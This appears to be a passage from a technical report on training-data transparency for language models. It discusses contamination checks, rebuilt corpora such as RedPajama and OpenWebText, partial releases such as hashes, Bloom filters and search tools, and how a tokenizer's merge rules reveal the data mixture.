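Contamination with test questions is usually far too small to appear in a table of each source's share of the corpus. A test with 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each contains 100,000 tokens. One complete copy would make up 0.0001% of a 100-billion-token corpus, and it could be in any of the sources.

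Dates are more useful than shares for ruling out contamination. The pool that Li, Fang and colleagues assembled contains only pages crawled before 2023, so it cannot include questions first written in 2024. It could include an old exam paper whose questions were later copied into a test. If a developer publishes the latest date for each source, readers can therefore rule out some contamination, provided that the test is new and original.

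Checking for overlap with older tests requires searching the training text. Li, Fang and colleagues released tools for finding overlaps, rather than removing test questions from their pool, and asked anyone who submitted a training set to report the results. A developer with a withheld corpus could publish the same kind of report, since a count of matching questions reveals none of the licensed text. Readers would have to trust the developer's search, though they could also test the finished model for signs of contamination.

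Tracing memorised text to its source is even harder with an aggregate report. Suppose a chatbot reproduces two paragraphs of a newspaper article, and the journalist who wrote it wants to know where the developer got them. The copy could have come from a licensed archive, the newspaper's website or a blog that quoted the article. Knowing that licensed news made up 5% of the corpus does not help her work out which.

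To trace song lyrics in C4, Deas and colleagues compared it with a large collection of hip-hop lyrics. They found that about 12% of the documents the classifier had flagged shared a sequence of eight tokens with a lyric. Matching whole lyrics exactly would not have worked, because websites had censored words, changed spellings or put the lyrics inside other text. Even an eight-token match can occur by chance, so somebody has to look at the document to establish that a passage is a copy.

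### Checking licences and re-running the study

A table that groups data by type of source rarely separates it by licence as well. *IndustryLLM* has a row for "curated and purchased technical sources", which covers encyclopedias, standards and white papers. Alibaba might have bought almost all of this text or very little of it. A publisher of technical standards could not tell from the row whether Alibaba had used its documents or paid for them.

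Reporting the share of text under each type of licence would be more informative. It would show how far a result depends on text that other researchers must pay for, and a developer could usually publish these shares without breaking a confidentiality clause. But they would reflect only the developer's view of its rights. To check that view, an outsider needs to know which terms apply to each source and, for disputed works, needs to see the contracts.

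Totals are no help for a re-run. Even Anna, who holds the same newspaper licence as the original team, could not start one knowing only that the team used "licensed news, 5 billion tokens". She would need to know which newspapers and years the team used and, if the archive has changed since, which version. A manifest would list these details, and she could then get the articles from the supplier without the team sending her any text.

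The team's three-point gain comes from a single pair of models. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some corpora, scores vary between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the team's scores vary that much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2 × √2), and a three-point gain could easily be luck. The team could check this without releasing the manifest or the articles by training each model several times with different random seeds and publishing all the scores.

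## Has a withheld corpus been rebuilt from its description?

Ben's attempt to rebuild the newspaper corpus has several real counterparts. Researchers have tried to rebuild the data behind GPT-2, the image model CLIP and the first Llama model from what OpenAI and Meta published. Nobody has shown that a rebuild recovered the original data, and the one direct comparison found large differences. Still, some models trained on rebuilt data scored as well as the originals, or better. Most of the data came from the public web, so these attempts mostly test whether the descriptions were good enough to work from, and licences matter less.

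### RedPajama and the first Llama model

Meta described its corpus more fully than most developers do. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) briefly describes each of seven public sources and gives its sampling weight, its size on disk and the number of passes the model made through it. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, followed this description and released RedPajama-V1, a corpus of about 1.2 trillion tokens.

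Meta's paper does not give the token count of each source, but readers can calculate it by multiplying the 1.4 trillion training tokens by the source's share and dividing by the number of passes. For Common Crawl, that is 1,400 billion × 67% ÷ 1.10, or 853 billion tokens. The last column of the table lists the gaps that Weber and colleagues recorded in the description.

| Source | Llama, calculated tokens | RedPajama tokens | What the rebuilders had to decide |
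|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 853 billion | 878 billion | Which crawls to use, how to build the quality classifier, where to set its threshold |
| C4 | 198 billion | 175 billion | Nothing recorded |
| GitHub (code) | 98 billion | 59 billion | Which files to remove as low quality |
| Books | 28 billion | 26 billion | How to find near-copies |
| arXiv | 33 billion | 28 billion | Nothing recorded |
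| Wikipedia | 26 billion | 24 billion | Which edition to use |
| Stack Exchange | 27 billion | 20 billion | Nothing recorded |

The close match in size for Common Crawl is weak evidence that the text was similar, because Weber and colleagues chose their filter's threshold to produce it. Meta had trained a classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, but its paper gave few details. Weber and colleagues downloaded 300,000 of the cited pages, trained their own classifier and removed every Common Crawl page that scored below 0.25, which left about as much text as Meta had.

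Weber and colleagues also departed from the description where it was fairly clear. Meta used five crawls from 2017 to 2020 but did not say which. Weber and colleagues used one crawl per year from 2019 to 2023, so three of their five were too recent. They took Wikipedia from March 2023, although Meta had specified June to August 2022.

Both teams used the public version of C4, yet RedPajama's token count for it is 12% lower, probably because the teams split text into tokens differently. Gaps of about that size for books, arXiv and Wikipedia may therefore mean little. The 40% gap for code is harder to explain this way, though token counts can vary more for code than for prose. The rebuilt corpus may still have enough code, since Meta trained its largest models on only 64% of its stored code, or 63 billion tokens.

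Removing duplicates can change the total much more. *Beyond Scale* (2023) reports that SlimPajama, a more thoroughly deduplicated version of RedPajama, has 627 billion tokens, about half as many as the original. A developer could truthfully describe either version as deduplicated.

RedPajama itself is now harder to reproduce. It originally included Books3, which Weber and colleagues removed because of copyright problems, so people who download the corpus today get less text than its first users did.

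### Why did the RedPajama model fall short?

Weber and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to test their corpus. The smaller one beat other open models of similar size. The larger one was trained on about a trillion tokens, as was Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama, but averaged 43.1 on a collection of 16 tests called HELM, compared with Llama's 47.2.

The researchers suspected that they had missed important details of Meta's data, and that their computer had also affected the results. They used the Summit supercomputer, whose older chips did not support the number format that developers now prefer for training. As a result, they had to lower the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. They used 0.00012, compared with Meta's 0.0003. They also reduced the rate linearly during training, whereas Meta followed a cosine curve.

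Weber and colleagues' model trailed Llama by an average of 9.8 points on the four HELM tests scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to different answers, and by 2.2 points on the other twelve. These results don't quite support their report that the model lagged only on the first kind of test.

On a second set of eight tests, the two models appear to tie at 68.8%. The tie probably comes from a mistake in scoring ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The table gives Llama 52.5% on it, but Meta had reported 72.8%. Without ARC-Easy, Llama leads by 2.4 points.

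OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* helps separate the effects of data and training. Two researchers in Berkeley trained another 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of RedPajama, this time with Meta's published training settings. It averaged 55% on 21 measures, compared with 53% for Llama. But Llama's average includes a doubtful 36% on one measure of HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes. Without that measure, both models average about 54%.

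The two teams ran several of the same tests. Weber and colleagues' model trailed Llama by about six points on the other measure of HellaSwag and on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, while the OpenLLaMA model trailed by one. Each team ran its own tests of Llama and got slightly different scores, so the comparison is rough. But both new models were trained on the same corpus, which suggests that the training settings caused much of the original shortfall.

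A team can evidently equal Llama's scores without having Llama's corpus, so equal scores don't show that RedPajama matched Meta's data. OpenLM Research dropped two tests on which its model did suspiciously well, perhaps because the corpus contained the questions. It later trained a second version on a different mix of data and describes that version as better than the first.

### OpenWebText and GPT-2

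In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a private corpus called WebText. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI built it. The company collected 45 million links from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, excluding links created after December 2017. It extracted the text, removed Wikipedia and duplicates, and applied cleaning rules that the paper does not specify.

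Researchers at Brown University, including two master's students, built OpenWebText as a replacement for OpenAI's WebText. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they had to guess how to clean the text. For example, they discarded documents shorter than 128 tokens, but OpenAI later released 260,000 WebText documents, some only 40 tokens long. The Brown team tried several times to get more details from OpenAI's researchers, without success.

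*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of offensive output from language models, compared the two corpora directly. This was possible because its researchers could analyse WebText itself.

| | WebText | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | About 8 million | About 8 million |
| Size | 40 GB | 38 GB |
| Documents that a classifier rated toxic | 4.3% | 2.1% |

Although the totals were almost identical, the researchers found only about 29% of WebText's documents in OpenWebText. This is a minimum, because they counted two documents as the same only if their short character sequences were at least 90% alike, so they could have missed pages that the two teams had extracted differently. The corpora also covered different but overlapping periods.

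The difference in toxicity is surprising, because OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. Radford and colleagues do not mention this list when they describe the dataset, and *RealToxicityPrompts* cites a separate OpenAI document for it. Anyone who used OpenWebText to estimate how much toxic text GPT-2 was trained on would have got about half the true figure, at least by this classifier's count.

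Gokaslan and colleagues at Brown nevertheless trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that performed much like GPT-2. They report similar perplexity, a measure that is lower when a model predicts text better, on most datasets. They took most of their training settings from another model, Grover, so the similar scores don't isolate the effect of the data.

A more recent attempt, *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (suzyahyah, 2025), had mixed results. A small model trained on OpenWebText matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag. It did not match GPT-2 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, or in perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Either the data or the hobbyist training setup could explain the difference.

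### LAION, MetaCLIP and the data behind CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, using 400 million pairs that it never released. It did say that it looked for captions matching about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), the queries were common words, word pairs and names from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary database. Other researchers did not know which websites the pairs came from.

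LAION used the finished CLIP model to help build a substitute for OpenAI's withheld training data. It collected images and captions from Common Crawl, then removed pairs that CLIP scored as a poor match. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2024) describes this kind of filtering as a way of distilling information from the withheld data, since CLIP had learned from those data which images and captions belong together. LAION's dataset was therefore only partly rebuilt from a description.

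*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) compares models trained on LAION's data with OpenAI's models. The table shows two models with the same architecture. ImageNet tests object recognition, VTAB+ combines 35 image tasks, and COCO tests whether a model can find the right picture for a caption.

| Training data | ImageNet | VTAB+ | COCO |
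|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 75.5% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| LAION, 2.3 billion pairs | 75.2% | 54.6% | 71.1% |

The ten-point difference on COCO suggests that LAION did not match OpenAI's data, despite similar results on ImageNet. However, LAION's dataset was also nearly six times larger.

The models also improved at different rates as the computing power used for training increased. Cherti and colleagues fitted curves of the form E = βC^α, where E is the error rate, C is the computing power, and β and α are constants. On ImageNet, α was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for LAION's, so ten times as much computing power would cut the error by about 31% with OpenAI's data and 22% with LAION's. On COCO, the cut would be larger with LAION's data, at about 17% compared with 11% for OpenAI's.

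The researchers think the data caused these differences because they largely matched OpenAI's training method. They used larger batches of examples, but changing the batch size in control experiments altered results by only 0.2 to 0.5%. The evidence is limited because they had only three OpenAI models to estimate each curve from.

MetaCLIP, a project led by researchers at Meta, tried to rebuild CLIP's training data without using CLIP as a filter. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024) complain that OpenAI gave "very limited information" about its data. They reconstructed the list of queries, matched it to captions from Common Crawl and balanced the number of pairs across queries. They then trained models with fixed settings so that only the data would differ.

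With 400 million pairs, a medium-sized MetaCLIP model scored 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for CLIP. Xu and colleagues report that using a billion pairs with the same training budget raised the score to 72.4%. The published method was evidently good enough to build a better dataset. But because MetaCLIP outscored CLIP under the same training settings, its pairs probably differed from OpenAI's in ways that affected the score.

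### Rebuilds in 2025 and 2026

Researchers trying to rebuild a corpus now have less information to work from. None of the 27 open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman examined came with its training code or with enough detail to reassemble the data. The rebuild in *DenseOn with the LateOn* was easier because all the sources were public.

Many teams now try to match a model's performance using different data. *Puro-2B* (2026) presents its model as a "Poor Lab's Qwen2-1.5B", after an Alibaba model. It notes that outsiders cannot reconstruct the training of Qwen or Google's Gemma because the developers do not release the exact corpus or sample order. It finds that three models with open data or reconstructible recipes match or beat several open-weight models of similar size on some tests.

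People often still call this reproduction. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a small GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public web corpus unrelated to WebText. In this report's terms that is a retest, because Karpathy did not try to recover the original data.

A model that matches another on one measure may still trail it on a second. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) compares several home-trained models with GPT-2. The home-trained model that followed instructions best had a prediction error of 3.42, lower than the 3.50 of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2. But after further training on instructions, it scored 20.7 out of 100 for following them, compared with 26.1 for OpenAI's model. Thomas treats differences of a point or two as noise, so this gap is probably real. Its cause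 was still unknown in July 2026, and the original data are only one possibility.

### What can a rebuilt model's score prove?

Very different corpora can produce the same test score, because a test measures only a few of the things a model learns. A model trained on OpenWebText was much like GPT-2, even though OpenWebText had half the proportion of toxic documents found in GPT-2's training data. Models trained on LAION's data matched OpenAI's on ImageNet but not on COCO. A rebuilt corpus that matches the original on one test may therefore be a poor substitute for it in studies of bias or memorised text.

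A low score is also hard to interpret, because a corpus rebuilt from an accurate description can still produce one. If OpenLM Research had not trained its own model on RedPajama, readers might reasonably have blamed Meta's description for the four-point gap on HELM, when the gap could have come from the learning rate, the choice of crawls or something Meta did not mention. Showing that a description is false would require evidence that contradicts a specific statement in it, such as a document from 2022 in a corpus said to end in 2020.

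Ben can avoid some of this uncertainty by first training a model only on public web text, as the original team did, if he can obtain the same files. If his model scores much lower than the team's, his training setup is probably at fault. If the scores match but adding news gains him only one point where the team gained three, the newspapers become a more likely explanation, though he would need several runs of each model to rule out luck.

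Better descriptions would have removed many of the guesses. Meta could have listed its five crawls on one line and published its classifier, its threshold and its rules for filtering code, all without distributing any web pages. The Brown team likewise needed OpenAI's cleaning rules and the exact dates of its links.

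## What can be released short of the text?

A developer that cannot share its training text can still release much more than a description of it, such as the code that cleaned the text, a list of web addresses, hashes of the files, or a tool for searching them. The table arranges seven options roughly by how much of the text they reveal.

| Release | What a reader can do with it | Terms that may still forbid it |
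|---|---|---|
| Processing code | Clean other text in the same way, look for mistakes | Few, unless licensed text comes bundled with the code |
| Addresses or identifiers, with a retrieval script | See the sources, fetch whatever is still available | Confidentiality clauses, database rights, platforms' bans on automated access |
| A hash of each file | Confirm that another copy is identical | Confidentiality clauses, bans on derived data |
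| A membership filter | Ask whether a passage was in the corpus | Confidentiality clauses, bans on derived data |
| Counts of words or word sequences | Study vocabulary and subject matter, sometimes look for phrases | Bans on derived data; copyright, if readers could reassemble the text |
| A search tool that returns snippets | Read the text around a match | Copyright in the snippets, bans on display, privacy law |
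| Part of the corpus | Read it and train on it | The terms of every document in that part |

### Processing code

If the newspaper team published its cleaning scripts, thresholds and any trained classifiers, Ben could process his own articles in the same way, and cleaning could no longer explain his smaller gain. The RedPajama team had to guess the thresholds and classifiers. Developers who want to meet the Open Source AI Definition have to release the cleaning code anyway. The code seldom contains licensed text, but accompanying files might, such as test examples copied from articles.

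Readers can also find mistakes in code that a description would not mention. In *CANDOR*, Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe 61 speech corpora that they assembled for research on dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by neurological injury or disease. Their program for testing speech-recognition models skipped any recording it could not open. In eight languages it left out the real dysarthric speech without warning, so the scores came from synthetic speech. Their Mandarin model had an error rate of 4.7% on synthetic speech and 33.7% on real recordings, so such a fault can make a model look far better than it is. The researchers found and corrected the fault, and plan to publish a record of it with the fix.

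Code does not show which files a team actually processed, as the failed PubMed download in *Teach reality, not ethics* illustrates.

### Address lists and retrieval scripts

A developer can publish a list of web addresses with a script that downloads the text at each one. Each reader then gets the text from its publisher, and the developer distributes none of it.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used this method for an audit of claims that compressed language models perform as well as the originals. The audit covered 17 sources, including research papers, model descriptions and company web pages. Singh checked the terms of each source before deciding whether to publish copies of the text. Four web pages carried no permission to republish them. Seven papers were on arXiv under its default licence, which gives only arXiv permission to distribute them.

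Singh therefore kept the saved copies private and published each source's address and exact version, a hash of each file, a manifest, and a script that downloads every source again and compares its hash with the recorded one. When Singh downloaded the sources again, 15 of the 17 matched. One of the others was a web page that returned different data when Singh fetched it twice within seconds, so no hash could identify it. For the other, Singh had no hash that predated the archived copy, so nobody can independently confirm that the copy was accurate.

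The match rate is high partly because the second download came soon after the first, apparently about two weeks later. Singh could also specify a version of each source, which is rarely possible for a newspaper's website. Over longer periods, many ordinary pages disappear. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later, compared with 8% of pages from 2023.

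Pages that are still online may have changed. A newspaper can correct an article, add a paragraph to it or put it behind a paywall without changing the address. A hash would show that a page had changed, but not how much. A developer that took its pages from Common Crawl can avoid most of these problems by listing each page's snapshot and record number, because the archive keeps pages as it found them. This works unless the archive later deletes a record.

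Everyone who runs the script needs their own legal basis for copying the pages, and if a platform forbids automated access, running the script may breach its terms.

### Hashes of files, addresses and words

Anna could use published hashes to confirm that her licensed articles matched the original team's. But a single extra space changes a hash, so she would also need to know how the team had prepared each file. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models help professionals to break their codes of ethics, using 15 Russian-language codes that are under copyright. For each clause whose wording it withholds, it gives the clause's location, a hash of the text and the rule for preparing the text before hashing.

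Muller and colleagues found five recordings in one corpus that duplicated others but started up to 1.1 seconds earlier or later. Comparing file hashes would not have detected these near-copies.

Hashes of web addresses can expose a secret source, just as hashes of its articles can. An outsider can recover much of a developer's published list by hashing known addresses and checking which results appear in it. Common Crawl's public index supplies such addresses, and the snapshots used for Olmo 3 held about 2.4 billion documents each on average. A computer that hashes 10 million addresses a second could work through a snapshot of that size in about four minutes.

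Some developers add a random string, called a salt, before hashing, which makes any previously computed table of hashes useless. But if the developer publishes the salt so that readers can check the list, an attacker can use it too, and needs only another four minutes.

The developer can prevent the attack by mixing a secret key into every hash, because nobody without the key can then compute matching values. The list could still serve as a commitment, but a website owner could no longer check whether her address was on it. She would have to ask the developer and trust the answer, or rely on an auditor who had the key.

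Outsiders can run some checks on hashes without knowing what they stand for. Muller and colleagues plan to publish lists of salted speaker hashes for their evaluation data, along with identifiers, durations and transcript hashes for the recordings. If the same speaker always has the same hash, an outsider could confirm that no speaker appears in both the training and test data, without receiving any recordings or transcripts. The researchers had not deposited any of this when they submitted the paper.

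This check depends on the original speaker labels being accurate. In one corpus, three identifiers each had almost all the same recordings as another identifier, so the researchers counted 38 speakers instead of 41. Hashes of the identifiers would have made each of these three speakers look like two people. Transcript hashes carry a different risk. Some of the corpora contain only single words or short commands, so an outsider could guess the words and check them against the hashes unless the researchers use a secret salt or key.

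Contracts can also restrict what can be released. One of the agreements behind *CANDOR* prohibits sharing "any derived data". Muller and colleagues consider this wording broad enough to cover a trained model, and it might also cover a list of hashes.

Individual words are even easier to guess than addresses. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to share annotations of copyrighted novels, such as labels for people and places, with readers who own the books. The method hashes each word but keeps only the first two characters of the result. On average, each word in the test novels then shares its hash with about 118 others, so a dictionary of hashes does not identify the word. A reader hashes her own copy in the same way, and a program lines up the two sequences.

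The researchers tested this on three public-domain novels. When the reader's edition was close to the original, the program matched between 98.7% and 99.79% of the words correctly. With more heavily revised editions, it got up to 8% wrong.

It is less clear whether shortened hashes would protect a novel from someone who does not own it. The context rules out most of the 118 alternatives, and a language model could check each of its guesses against the published hash. Amalvy and colleagues use this technique to fill gaps where the reader's edition differs, and they acknowledge it weakens their legal argument. They expect reconstruction to fail without a very similar copy, but their experiments cover only readers who have one.

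### Bloom filters and Data Portraits

A developer can let readers check whether a passage is in the training data without publishing the text or a list of hashes. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposes publishing a Bloom filter, a compact record of the items in a set.

The filter starts as a row of m bits, all set to 0. To store a passage, a program applies k hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To look up a passage, the program checks the same k positions. If any of them is 0, the passage is not in the set. If all are 1, the passage is probably in the set, but other passages may have set those bits by chance.

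After the program has stored n passages, the chance that a particular bit is still 0 is about e^(−kn/m). A false positive requires all k bits to be 1, so its probability is:

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per stored item and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7. About 50.3% of the bits are then 1, so p is 0.503⁷, or about 0.8%. With 14 bits per item and 10 hash functions, p falls to about 0.1%.

Marone and Van Durme built a filter for the Pile by dividing the text into consecutive 50-character pieces and adding each one to the filter, using about 14 bits per piece. The filter took up 27 GB, about 3% of the corpus's size. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and measured 0.07% on newspaper articles published after the Pile's release. A filter for the 5 billion tokens in the newspaper study, or roughly 20 billion characters, would need about 0.7 GB.

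A reader doesn't know where the stored pieces begin, so the program checks every run of 50 characters in the reader's passage. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain one complete piece. A test question of 150 characters has 101 runs to check, and if each has a 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is about 10%. But a real copy of the question would contain at least two complete pieces that start exactly 50 characters apart. Requiring such a pair reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 1 in 20,000, assuming that the errors are independent.

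This makes the filter useful for detecting contamination. Marone and Van Durme found that the Pile contained a complete document from a 2020 test of English–Inuktitut translation. Ben could use a similar filter to check whether the licensed newspapers had printed long passages from the reading test. He could not learn this from the token totals or Anna's re-run.

He could easily miss shorter or altered questions, since one changed character in each piece is enough to hide a copy. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), a study of whether code models prefer bugs or their corrections, describes a related problem: a snippet too short for the filter needs surrounding code added, and a match may then come entirely from the added code. The filter also does not show where a match came from, so the journalist tracing her article could not tell whether the source was the licensed archive or a blog. And outsiders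 have to trust that the developer put the whole corpus into the filter.

An attacker can use the filter to test guesses about the text. If a developer stored every overlapping run of characters, an attacker who knew one passage could extend it by trying each possible next character. Storing non-overlapping pieces makes this much harder, because the attacker has to guess the next 50 characters at once. Predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, would still be easy to confirm.

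*StarCoder* (2023) describes using the same method for the training data of a code model. The 26 GB filter quickly checks whether the model has copied existing code, and users can then consult a full search index. Because this corpus and the Pile were both public, neither example shows whether a newspaper publisher would accept such a filter for its archive.

### Word counts and word sequences

HathiTrust, a partnership of libraries that holds millions of scanned books, publishes data called extracted features. These list how often each word appears on each page, but not the order of the words, and they cover books still under copyright. Readers can use the counts to study vocabulary, subject matter or language. If Ben had word counts for each newspaper article, he could compare them with counts from his own copies. He could not use them to confirm that an article contained a test question,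 because all the question's words might appear in unrelated sentences.

Counts of longer sequences would allow that search, but they also make the text easier to reconstruct. Suppose a table contains the five-word sequences "the minister resigned on Monday" and "minister resigned on Monday after". They overlap by four words, so a program can join them and look for another sequence that starts with "resigned on Monday after". If there is only one, its last word must be the next word in the text.

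Long sequences are usually unique. In a large part of the Pile, Marone and Van Durme found that only 1.6% of 50-character sequences appeared elsewhere, compared with 7.5% of 25-character sequences and 79% of 10-character ones. Fifty characters are about eight words, so a complete table of eight-word sequences would probably let a reader reassemble most of the text. A developer could leave out sequences that appear in only a few documents, but this would also remove any test question that had leaked just once.

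Descriptions of a text can also reproduce its wording. Anichkov and colleagues publish fields for each clause of a professional code, such as who must act and under what conditions. They compared these fields with the withheld wording of 1,898 clauses, counting only matches of at least ten consecutive words. Readers could recover more than half of the wording for 53 clauses, and all of it for one. The researchers disclose this and rely on a Russian rule that permits quotation for scholarly purposes. Other developers could make the same comparison before a release, since they have both the original text and the derived data.

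### Search tools

A search tool gives readers some of the context missing from counts and filters. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes one for ROOTS, the 1.6 TB corpus used to train the language model BLOOM. Users can search for an exact phrase or for related text. The tool returns snippets of up to 128 words, obscures most personal information and lets users report passages that may violate privacy or copyright. It links to the original page when possible, but only part of the corpus has recorded web addresses.

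The tool has already helped detect contamination in XNLI, a test of language understanding in many languages, which a search showed was unsuitable for evaluating BLOOM. Snippets can also show that a count is misleading. ROOTS mentions the death of Queen Elizabeth 231 times, but the references are to Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, so BLOOM could not have learned from them about the death of Elizabeth II.

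Readers can investigate memorised text in the same way. BLOOM correctly completed a famous speech from *Hamlet* but not a less famous line from *Macbeth*. Piktus and colleagues found the *Hamlet* speech in at least 47 sources in the corpus and the *Macbeth* line in at least seven.

A search tool takes more work to maintain than a downloadable file. The indexes for related-text searches alone occupy 2.5 TB, more than the corpus itself, and somebody has to keep the servers running.

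The tool could also leak documents. Piktus and colleagues say that reconstructing the full corpus from short snippets is impractical, while Marone and Van Durme warn that users of an exact-search service could extract whole documents by extending their queries. Both claims are plausible, because copying 1.6 TB in snippets would take an enormous number of searches, but somebody who wanted one 600-word article might get it in about ten by searching for the last words of each snippet. A developer could limit such copying by capping how much of each document the tool shows to anyone.

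The law on snippets also varies. In 2015 a US appeals court held that Google's scanning of books for search was fair use, a decision Amalvy and colleagues cite to support their method. But a newspaper's licence might forbid displaying any of its text. In the European Union, press publishers' rights cover all but very short extracts, and 128 words may be too long to be exempt.

### Part of the corpus

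A developer can also release the documents it is free to share. Readers can examine this subset in full, but it may differ from the rest of the training data because the developer selected it by licence, not at random.

Anichkov and colleagues released test questions for ten of their 15 professional codes. Three of the other five belong to two rightsholders that prohibit reuse. A third rightsholder permits links to its code but not the publication of data derived from it. The last code has no published terms of use and no established edition. The researchers drafted permission requests to the first two rightsholders but did not send them. They also held back 220 pairs of questions from the ten released codes to help detect whether later models have trained on the published questions.

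They did not recalculate their main results on the ten codes. They had chosen all 15 by fixed criteria, and they argue that dropping some for copyright reasons would change what the test measures. This is reasonable, but it means readers cannot reproduce the main scores from the release.

The researchers report how much the missing codes affect the scores of the 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode they tested. Each score measures how often the answers avoided breaching a code. Without the five withheld codes, every score rises by between 0.7 and 5.2 percentage points, because those codes were harder, but all 59 pairs of models with a statistically clear difference stay in the same order. A reader can therefore use the released questions to check which models do better, but should expect higher scores than those in the paper.

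In *CANDOR*, the releasable part is much less representative. Nine of the 31 corpora with dysarthric speech have open licences, but they contain only 8.2% of the hours of such speech. Much of the imbalance comes from one large English corpus, without which the open share of hours rises to 31.2%. Muller and colleagues report both figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on that corpus.

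The newspaper team could release more than most teams. Its first model used only public web text, which also supplied 95 billion of the second model's 100 billion tokens. If the team listed the Common Crawl record for each page and published its code, Ben could train the first model on the same data. He would need a substitute only for the second model's 5 billion tokens of news.

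## Can outsiders check the report from the model alone?

Hash lists, membership filters and search tools are available only if a developer publishes them. Often a developer releases just an aggregate report, the model and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Researchers have devised tests for traces of the training text in the model and the tokenizer.

| Question | What the test measures | What the tester needs |
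|---|---|---|
| What mix of text did the developer use? | The order in which the tokenizer learned its tokens | The tokenizer, samples of each kind of text |
| Did the developer use this website? | How much of the site's text falls on rare tokens | The tokenizer, similar tokenizers trained for comparison |
| Did the model train on this document? | How well the model predicts it | The model's probability for each token |
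| Did it train on this dataset? | Whether it predicts the dataset better than similar unseen text | Usually the same probabilities |
| Did it train on this benchmark? | How well it predicts or completes the questions | Probabilities or ordinary answers |

### Inferring the mix from a tokenizer

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. A program splits text into single bytes (one per letter in plain English) and finds the most frequent adjacent pair, perhaps "t" and "h". It joins them into a new token wherever they occur, records the pair as a merge rule, and counts again. After tens of thousands of rounds, it has an ordered list of rules. Developers often publish this list even for private models, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their bills.

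Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from such lists to the mix of text. Each rule shows that one pair was more frequent than every other pair at that point. Suppose a tokenizer's training text was a mix of English and computer code, and samples of each contain these pairs per 1,000 bytes:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 2 | 30 |
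| "t" and "h" | 20 | 4 |
| Semicolon and line break | 0 | 24 |

Let a be the share of code. If the first rule joins two spaces, that pair must have been at least as frequent in the mix as "th":

2(1 − a) + 30a ≥ 20(1 − a) + 4a

This gives a ≥ 41%. If the second rule joins "t" and "h", that pair must have been at least as frequent as the semicolon and line break:

20(1 − a) + 4a ≥ 24a

This gives a ≤ 50%, so two rules are enough to place the share of code between 41% and 50%. A real list can produce billions of these inequalities. Some of them conflict because the researchers count pairs in their own samples, not in the developer's text. They therefore look for the shares that violate the inequalities least overall.

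To measure its accuracy, they trained tokenizers on known mixes. The table converts their results into the typical error in each estimated share.

| Mix | Typical error (percentage points) | Error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 languages | 0.02 | 20 |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 | 20 |
| Web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code | 1.3 | 20 |
| 10 languages | 0.01 | 12 |
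| 10 languages, with web text in the tokenizer but samples from Wikipedia | 1.7 | 12 |

Different kinds of English text are harder to tell apart than languages because they share a vocabulary. The last row is closest to an outsider's position, since an outsider cannot sample the withheld corpus. With an error of one or two points, an outsider could still detect a report that gave 5% for a source that really supplied 20%.

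A tokenizer may not reflect the model's training data, because a developer can train the two on different text. Meta reported that 82% of the first Llama model's training data came from two collections of web pages and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues inferred from the tokenizer that its own training data was 11.3% web pages and 23.1% books. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer mainly from books, whose vocabulary is more standard, so the mismatch does not show that Meta's report was wrong. For Llama 3, Meta copied the first 100,000 merge rules from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer, so those rules reflect OpenAI's choice of text.

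The shares can differ even when a team uses the same corpora for both. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), packing documents into training sequences discarded between 30% and 44% of the text, and some languages lost more than others. With a tokenizer trained only on English, Tamil's share of the training text was 41% lower than its share of the text drawn from the corpora.

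Newer methods have improved the estimates but not removed this problem. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, estimate each token's frequency from its position in the vocabulary, since tokenizers learn common tokens first. They tested the method on the tokenizer of SmolLM, one of the few models with published training data. The estimated shares of the three data sources had an average relative error of about 6%, compared with 9.1% for Hayase and colleagues' method.

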